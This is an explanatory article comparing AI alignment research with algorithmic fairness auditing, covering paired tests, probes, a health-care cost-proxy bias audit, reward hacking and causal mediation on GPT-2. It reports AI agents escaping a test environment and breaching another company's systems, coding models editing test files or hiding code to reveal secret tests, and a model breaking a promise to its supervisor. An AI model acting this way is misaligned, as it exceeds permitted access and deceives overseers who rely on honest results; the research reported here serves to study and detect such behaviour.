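# Methods shared by AI alignment research and algorithmic fairness auditing

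## What alignment research and fairness auditing have in common

Alignment research studies whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system does what the people responsible for it want, and how to make it do so. Fairness auditing systematically tests a system for unjust or unlawful differences in how it treats people or groups. Both look for behaviour that a system's makers did not intend or would not defend, and that a good average benchmark score can hide.

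One example of a fairness failure, from *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), is face recognition software that performs worse for people with darker skin or feminine features, and worse still for people with both. Developers can cause this without intending to. If they train the software on downloaded photographs of celebrities, the model will probably do badly on groups that are rare among celebrities. For alignment, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents (models that take actions on a computer over many steps) escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had gone outside the limits their developers set, though no social group fared worse than another.

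University researchers do much of the fairness work. They publish at specialist conferences such as FAccT and AIES, but many of their papers appear at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Regulators also take part, and the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office has its own framework for auditing AI systems. Alignment research is done mainly at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Much of it appears as preprints and blog posts. The part of alignment research closest to a fairness audit is the alignment audit, a systematic search for goals or behaviour in a model that its developers did not intend.

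### The basic terms

The word *bias* has a descriptive use and a moral one. Fazelpour and Danks start from the descriptive use, in which bias is a systematic deviation from some statistical, legal or moral standard. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. The model has a statistical bias if its predictions differ systematically from the records of past students, and a moral bias if they depend in an illegitimate way on a student's gender. A model can have one bias without the other. If racism at the university held earlier students back, a model that matches their records perfectly has no statistical bias but still perpetuates the racism.

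Other writers put the moral sense first. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins with prejudicial, discriminatory and unjust outcomes. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* points out that in policy debates, the word also implies demands that someone repair the algorithm, compensate those it harmed or restrict its use. The descriptive sense is more useful for comparing the two fields. In this sense, a bias is a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by some feature of the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. Fairness auditors care most about shifts caused by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender that by law or ethics should not drive a decision. Alignment researchers study shifts with other causes, such as a hint about which answer the user would like to hear.

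Intended behaviour is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, as distinct from what they trained it on and from what it does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists four reasons why the models still depart from that description. Training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. The fourth reason, and the most interesting for an auditor, is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong when the situation changes. Some fairness failures fit that account well enough for researchers to call them alignment failures. Others do not, because a system can do exactly what its owner intends and still be unfair. The two fields also disagree about what a good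 result is.

Both fields rely on experiments. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an audit for discrimination as an experiment that controls the factors that may influence a decision. In the simplest version, the paired test, an auditor gives a model two inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. If decisions shift across many pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, the name caused the shift.

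A paired test needs only black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internals or training data. Other methods need more access. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Goyal and colleagues divide access into levels, starting with the output alone, then adding the scores or probabilities behind it, then the activations of the layer nearest the output, and then those of each earlier layer. The highest level is white-box access, where the auditor sees all of the model's internals. Many language models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, which an auditor can read if the developer makes it visible.

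### The shared techniques

| Technique | Use in fairness work | Use in alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Submit job applications that differ only in a name suggesting race or gender | Ask the same question with and without a hint or an instruction to deceive |
| Analysis of stated reasons | Check whether a model's reasons for a decision leave out race or gender when these changed it | Read the chain of thought for plans or influences that the answer does not mention |
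| Intervention on activations | Replace or remove the activations that carry gender, and see whether the decision changes | Do the same for a concept such as truthfulness, and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Planted fault | Train classifiers to have a gap between two groups, and score methods for measuring it | Train hidden behaviour into a model, and score auditors on whether they find it |
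| Outside audit | Test a deployed system, under a legal duty or without the owner's help | Test a company's model from outside, usually at the company's invitation |

A planted fault (fourth row) is a known defect that researchers train into a model on purpose, so that they can check an auditing method against the truth. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such models for alignment audits. On the fairness side, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying rewards or penalties for a gap between the average predictions for two groups. They then trained a second network, a probe, to estimate the gap from a limited number of queries. They used the same general design to build probes to detect lies by four large language models, and asked in each case whether more access, more data or a larger probe helps an auditor most.

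For the fairness gap, a larger set of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside. Deeper access helped more with detecting lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies, activations from the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly higher than probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, which scored 0.90.

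The advantage is less secure when an auditor doesn't know what kind of lie to look for. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly picked up traces of the instruction to lie in the training examples.

### How separate the fields are

The people who use these techniques mostly work separately, although the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured it by co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 216 hand-picked keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. Because keywords alone had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, they used a language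 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each matching paper was mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers. Human annotators agreed with the model on more than 90% of the 120 decisions they checked. Authors were classed as "pure" safety if their papers matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if they matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one community, compared with about half if groups of these sizes paired at random. But the published rates imply that this figure leaves out the 51% of the network's 4,564 authors who were mixed, and counts only links among researchers wholly in safety or wholly in ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. For every link between the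 two communities, that makes 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Links within a community therefore make up 4.91 of every 5.91, or 83.1%, which leaves no room for links to mixed authors.

Their other measures show a milder separation. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are at least as far from one another as from safety researchers.

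*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what 3,555 papers argue. Of these, 1,775 come from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 are safety papers from an earlier dataset, 35 laboratories and organisations, and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Of the papers with an available full text, 95.4% scored low on both. Of the rest, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without engaging with the other field's positions, 32 engaged mainly to reject the other field's framing, and 59 engaged with the other field's positions and joined the two fields' problems.

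The scoring is somewhat unreliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. The count of 59 could easily be wrong by a fair amount, but an error large enough to overturn the 95.4% figure seems much less likely.

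The 95.4% figure is evidence that the two fields seldom discuss each other, but not that they use different tools. The model was instructed not to count using the other field's concepts or methods as engagement, so a fairness paper that borrows an alignment technique but never discusses alignment research as a field counts as disengaged.

"Safety" and "ethics" are also much wider categories than alignment and fairness auditing. Roytburg and Miller count explainability and robustness as safety, and privacy, copyright and job losses as ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers under a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems. Only 27.3% of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety met this definition. Of the 4,226 papers that Silva classed as ethics, 42.1% were about fairness and discrimination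 and 4.2% were mainly about auditing. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 14 were mainly about scheming and deception and 13 about auditing. Alignment audits often appear in company reports and preprints, which Silva did not collect, but the bibliometric figures plainly describe the research around the two fields more than the fields themselves.

### Which methods the studies find shared

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks and remedies in their papers by hand, from titles and abstracts, and found several overlaps between ethics and safety research. Researchers in both fields explain a system's decisions with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, and counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have changed the decision. Both fields also audit systems. Ethics researchers developed bias detection and standard documentation for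 datasets and models, while safety researchers write risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the overlap in learning human values most striking. Both fields study how to elicit people's preferences and train a system to follow them, and the 59 joining papers take up this subject far more often than the disengaged ones. About 31% of the joining papers address moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers.

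Papers that join the two fields almost never cover technical robustness, the work of keeping a model reliable under attack or on unfamiliar data. About a fifth of the disengaged papers propose robustness methods, but none of the 59 joining papers does. Transparency and explanation methods are also rarer in the joining papers than in the disengaged ones, even though both fields use them. The joining papers tend to cover values and governance, and the technical overlap is mostly in papers that do not mention it.

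The evidence is mixed on whether the two fields share methods for studying model internals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list most research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and the monitoring of chains of thought, as exclusive to safety. Silva found that 37.6% of safety papers analyse model internals, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers. But 2.2% of the 4,226 ethics papers is about 93 papers. A corpus drawn from FAccT and AIES would miss many of them, since by Silva's count 65.8% of ethics papers appear at general machine learning and language conferences. One of those conferences, ICLR, hosted a workshop in April 2026 on the overlap between alignment and fairness, Tang, Ganesh and colleagues' *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (2026).

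## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Developers often cannot train a model on the thing they care about because nobody has recorded it. They train it instead on a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope will track it closely. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited an American health-care algorithm that scored patients by how much their care would cost, as a proxy for how much care they needed. Cost did not track need closely, and at a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

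### How the algorithm chose patients

Health systems use the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and ask developers to predict need.

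Need is also hard to measure, so the developers made a second substitution, using medical spending in place of need. The algorithm takes in a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label, the quantity the developers trained it to predict, is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

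Cost seemed a reasonable choice. Insurance claims record it well, whereas health has many dimensions and no single measure. Sicker patients cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The rest of the industry also predicted cost, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did so.

### Patients with equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested the score for calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if patients who receive the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

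E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. (Calibration is one of several definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict, as the dispute over the COMPAS score for criminal defendants shows.)

Whether the algorithm looks fair depends on the outcome used to check it. It looks fair when that outcome is cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

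Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern: at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in diabetes severity alone, 0.6 percentage points on the standard blood test, implies a 30% difference in mortality.

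Both results can hold because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty still makes care harder to reach, for example when patients lack transport or can't get time away from work or childcare. Discrimination and distrust of the health system probably contribute too. Under these conditions, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately must underestimate the needs of Black patients, and predicting cost more accurately would not help.

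To see how the disparity affected enrolment, the auditors simulated a fairer ranking. They compared a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which a predictor would not know in advance, so this increase is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

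The doctors' discretion made little difference to the share of Black patients in the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

### Replacing the label

If predicting cost caused the racial bias, training an algorithm to predict something else should reduce that bias. The auditors trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

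| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms predict reasonably well by the usual measures. The one trained on chronic conditions captures almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total costs, and 4.4 percentage points less of total cost. But it nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those it selects. A developer who compared the three only on accuracy would have little reason to think the choice of label mattered so much.

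Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on past data, and when the paper appeared, the improved version was still planned for a later round of development.

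### What access the discovery needed

Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually have only black-box access. In this case the hospital could supply the inputs, the scores and the patients' later medical records, and the auditors knew what the algorithm was trained to predict. The scores and medical records were enough to find the disparity, and knowing the prediction target let the auditors explain it and propose a remedy. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

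Simpler audits would have missed the problem. Since race was not an input, a paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have produced identical scores. A comparison of selection rates might even have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold. White-box access to the model would not have been enough either, because finding the bias required data on patients' health. The case supports the claim in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

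The same problem occurs outside medicine. Police algorithms predict recorded crime, which also depends on where the police look, and hiring algorithms predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the errors in proxies are often systematic, for example when arrests stand in for offences. Analysts often assume instead that the errors are only random noise, which would tend to cancel out across a group.

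### Three gaps

The hospital algorithm had the wrong target because its developers trained it to predict cost, while the programme was meant to address need. Two other faults can produce equally objectionable results but require different remedies.

A model trained on the correct target can still rely on an unintended signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but that the model was not meant to use. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. Another model, trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image. Similarly, a classifier of people's occupations may rely on gender.

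The last possibility is an unjust intention, where the model does what its owners want but what they want is unfair. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital tool that predicted how long patients would stay. The hospital planned to assign case managers, who help to arrange discharge, to patients with short predicted stays, so that it could treat more people. The model learned that patients from poorer areas tend to stay longer, so patients from richer areas would have received a disproportionate share of the help. The hospital abandoned the tool before using it. *AI pitfalls* treats this as another bad proxy. That is correct if the hospital aimed to help the patients who most needed a case manager. But if it aimed to free beds quickly, the tool would have served that aim well, and the unfairness would have come from the aim itself.

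A better label fixes a wrong target, and more varied training data may correct a wrong lesson, but neither helps when the intention is unjust. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) make this point about predictive policing, where a more accurate model would not resolve many of the ethical objections. They argue that when ethnicity influences nearly every piece of information a model could use, an algorithm hides the problems of a system that needs fundamental change.

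Sorting a real case into one of these classes requires knowing what the system's owners intended, which is often unclear. The cost algorithm counts as a wrong target because its stated purpose was to predict complex health needs. If health systems actually wanted to save money, cost could instead be the right target for an unjust intention. This objection is only partly convincing, because care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that send patients to hospital. Even a health system that cared only about money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs, and that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

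### Reward hacking

Alignment researchers are most familiar with the problem of choosing the wrong target from reinforcement learning. Developers write a reward function that scores a model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without achieving what the developers wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a model for points, expecting high scores to reflect good racing. The model learned to score highly by circling around a set of targets, and never finished the race.

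The boat-racing agent was rewarded for points as a proxy for racing, much as the health-care algorithm used cost as a proxy for need. But the agent could choose actions that raised its score without racing well, while the health-care algorithm only predicted costs and could not change them. A model in reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and keeps those that earn reward, so a loophole that ordinary players would seldom find can become its main strategy.

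Language models that write code give more recent examples. Developers commonly reward these models for code that passes automatic tests, and two models that Redwood Research trained this way learned to edit the test files. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

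More careful developers would make fewer such mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that they could not avoid them all. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. Economists have long held that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, because people cannot foresee them all, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a developer may do better to weaken or omit an easily measured reward when other important outcomes cannot be rewarded.

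### Setting the grader against the user

A model can also hack a reward out of narrow habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it has learned about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. In one example from their post about the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

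Such cases are rarely this visible. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the user. The researchers, at OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, therefore had to make the grader's preference differ from the user's. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They did not simply state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

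Teaching the model about the grader alone proved misleading. In early trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to infer that other parties shared it. So they trained two copies with opposite facts. In one, the grader wants some feature f (say, single quotation marks in code) and the user wants its opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

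gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the user wants f

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. The same method can test conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, or between the grader and an invented European law used as a control.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later versions simply absorb documents better.

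In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Instead, it became more honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished.

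There is reasonable evidence that the method measures what it should. In Redwood's test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap on one coding-style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. In a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had separately judged that this model learned reward hacking less strongly. The method did worse with a model the researchers had trained to please users. That model slightly preferred the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the training had not worked. The o3 trend also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and uncertain on two of the four main evaluations.

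### Where the proxy and the real thing part

Both studies depend on cases where a proxy differs from what it stands for. Cost usually rises with need, and a grader usually rewards what users want, so average performance cannot show whether a model follows the proxy or the target. Obermeyer and colleagues found cases where the two differ in existing records, because unequal access to care had already separated cost from need for Black patients. Højmark and colleagues had no such records, so they created the disagreement by experiment. Both studies also needed a second measure that did not depend on the proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records, and Højmark and colleagues used preferences they had written themselves.

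The remedies are less alike. The health-care algorithm improved when its developers changed the label. A better grader may not fix a reward-seeking model, because the model has learned to seek high scores from whatever grades it. Adding training cases in which graders punish bad behaviour may not help either, since a model that predicts the grader correctly will pass those too.

### Whether unfairness is a kind of misalignment

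If the two fields look for the same fault in the same way, fairness might simply be a part of alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say so directly, calling problems of fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems". Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A system is misaligned if it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans.
2. The relevant humans include the designer, the user and others whom the system affects.
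3. These people value fairness, for example that employers choose applicants on ability and not on race or gender.
4. An unfair algorithm acts on an objective that leaves this value out.
5. An unfair algorithm is therefore misaligned.

They state the first two steps and the conclusion explicitly, and imply the others in their discussion of hiring. The argument fits the cost algorithm well because its designers wanted to find patients in need, but their objective left out part of what they wanted.

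An unjust intention is a test case for the second step. Much alignment work considers a narrower group of people. Højmark and colleagues, for instance, define intent-alignment as doing what the user or developer intends. By that definition, the tool for predicting hospital stays was aligned if the hospital wanted to free beds, but it was still unfair. A system can then be unfair without being misaligned, so the conclusion fails.

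Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count everyone affected, including the patients from poorer areas. But the hospital and those patients want different things, so "the true welfare of relevant humans" is not a single goal that a system could match. Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that people's own assessments of their welfare cannot be combined into a coherent whole without a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that some people's values will inevitably lose out. Every system that affects many people is therefore misaligned with some of them. Deciding which of those people have been wronged requires a view of what is fair, which the definition of misalignment does not provide.

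Their proposed solution doesn't either. They want AI systems to learn which actions a community would punish, whatever its norms are, much as a removal worker knows, without being told, not to knock over a vase. That would help when a system has been given the wrong target. But in a community that tolerates discrimination, the system would learn to tolerate it too.

Later writers keep fairness within alignment by treating the choice of whose interests a system serves as part of the problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates three sources of misalignment: the objective, the information people have about the system, and the "principals", the people whose interests count. A system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned because it serves one group's interests while harming another's.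 LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions must decide whom a system should be aligned with and what trade-offs to accept.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. In a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel added that developers must be able to justify a system to the people it affects, and proposed fair processes for choosing the principles.

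These accounts make it easier to defend the claim that fairness is a case of alignment, but they do so by including fairness in the definition of alignment. The claim holds for wrong targets and wrong lessons, where the owners themselves would object to the result. For unjust intentions, it holds only under this wider definition, which alignment auditors do not usually test against. For example, an auditor who checked the hospital-stay tool against its owners' wish to free beds would have found nothing wrong with it.

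## Finding the parts of a language model that carry gender bias

A biased output shows that a model has a problem, but not which part of the model causes it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) developed a method for finding the responsible parts and tried it on gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The method, now called activation patching, has become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Some researchers consider interpretability critical for deploying advanced AI safely.

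Paired tests, an older approach, show that a model's output changes with gender, but not where in the network the change arises. Another older approach trains a probe to read gender from the activations. This shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. To connect the two approaches, Vig and colleagues changed the activations themselves and measured the effect on the output.

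### The drug and the aspirin

One method for finding these parts comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that lies between the cause and the outcome.

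The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it. The direct effect is the difference the drug would make if the patient took only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The indirect effect is the change in recovery if the patient didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have with it, so that any change must come from the aspirin.

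Pearl also applies the distinction to discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the decision directly, or indirectly through qualifications. American courts ask about the direct effect, namely whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different sex and everything else had been the same.

Researchers can run these experiments exactly on a neural network. They can run the network on one input, record every activation, then run it again on another input and overwrite any activation they like. They can't do the same with people, because one patient cannot both take and not take the drug.

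### "The nurse said that"

In Vig and colleagues' version, the input takes the place of the drug, a component of the network takes the place of the aspirin, and the model's preference between two pronouns takes the place of recovery. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "he" or "she". Their measure of bias, y, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

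y = P("he") / P("she")

For the nurse prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y was about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean no preference. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the probability of "he" to 31.5% and lowered that of "she" to 2.4%, which increased y to about 13.1.

The next step is to pick a component and control it separately from the prompt. Write y(prompt, component) for the ratio when the model reads one prompt while the chosen component has the activation it would have for another. The three effects are then:

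total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

In the example, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the indirect effect, the prompt still contains "nurse", but the component behaves as it would if the prompt contained "man". If this change alone raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1, a small part of the total. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over 2,873 prompts, made by putting 169 professions into 17 sentence templates. For jobs stereotyped as male, such as doctor, they used "woman" instead of "man" and inverted the ratio.

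The researchers used these prompts to study neurons, the individual units whose activations make up a layer. In a second experiment, they examined attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. A typical prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model had to choose between "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the model's preference shifted.

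The second experiment is the better test of bias. A model with no gender stereotypes should be about as likely to choose the nurse for "he" as for "she", so its total effect should be close to zero. In the first experiment, a model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse prompt, but it should still prefer "he" after "the man". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. The total effect in the first experiment therefore partly measures stereotypes and partly measures ordinary knowledge of English. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

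### A few components, and larger effects in larger models

The effects were sparse, meaning that a small share of the components produced most of them. In the small version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six chosen were in the fourth and fifth layers. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron. Many of the other components reduced the effect, so a well-chosen few that left them out could match the whole set.

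More than half of the selected neurons were in the model's first two layers. This is partly expected, because the first layer holds the representation of the word itself, so overwriting all of it at "nurse" amounts to changing the word to "man".

The table gives the average total effect in five versions of GPT-2. The last column gives the sum of the indirect effects from changing the neurons one at a time.

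| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, pronoun sentences | Total effect, professions | Neuron effects added up, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 | 0.01 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 0.12 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.47 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 0.43 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| Extra large | 1,558 | 0.66 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

On the pronoun sentences, larger models mostly showed larger effects. Vig and colleagues suggest that a larger model imitates its training text more accurately and so picks up more of its bias. Their main results leave out sentences with negative or weak effects, which raises the figures but doesn't change the order of the five models. On the profession sentences, size made little consistent difference until the largest model. A small GPT-2 with random weights scored only 0.12 on these sentences, so the effect comes from training,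 although training also teaches a model that "he" goes with "man".

The separate effects of the attention heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, so the heads worked mostly independently. For neurons in the small model, however, the separate effects added up to only 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, so scoring neurons one at a time would have missed nearly all of it.

### From gender bias to activation patching

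Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same approach to find where a model stores facts. They credit Vig and colleagues with showing that causal mediation suits the problem, and call their own version causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
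2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the end of the subject's name recovered an average of 8.7 points.

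In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) moved from studying single components to studying a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. All five authors were affiliated with Redwood Research. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Their method, path patching, changes what one component passes to another along a chosen route. They describe it as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method.

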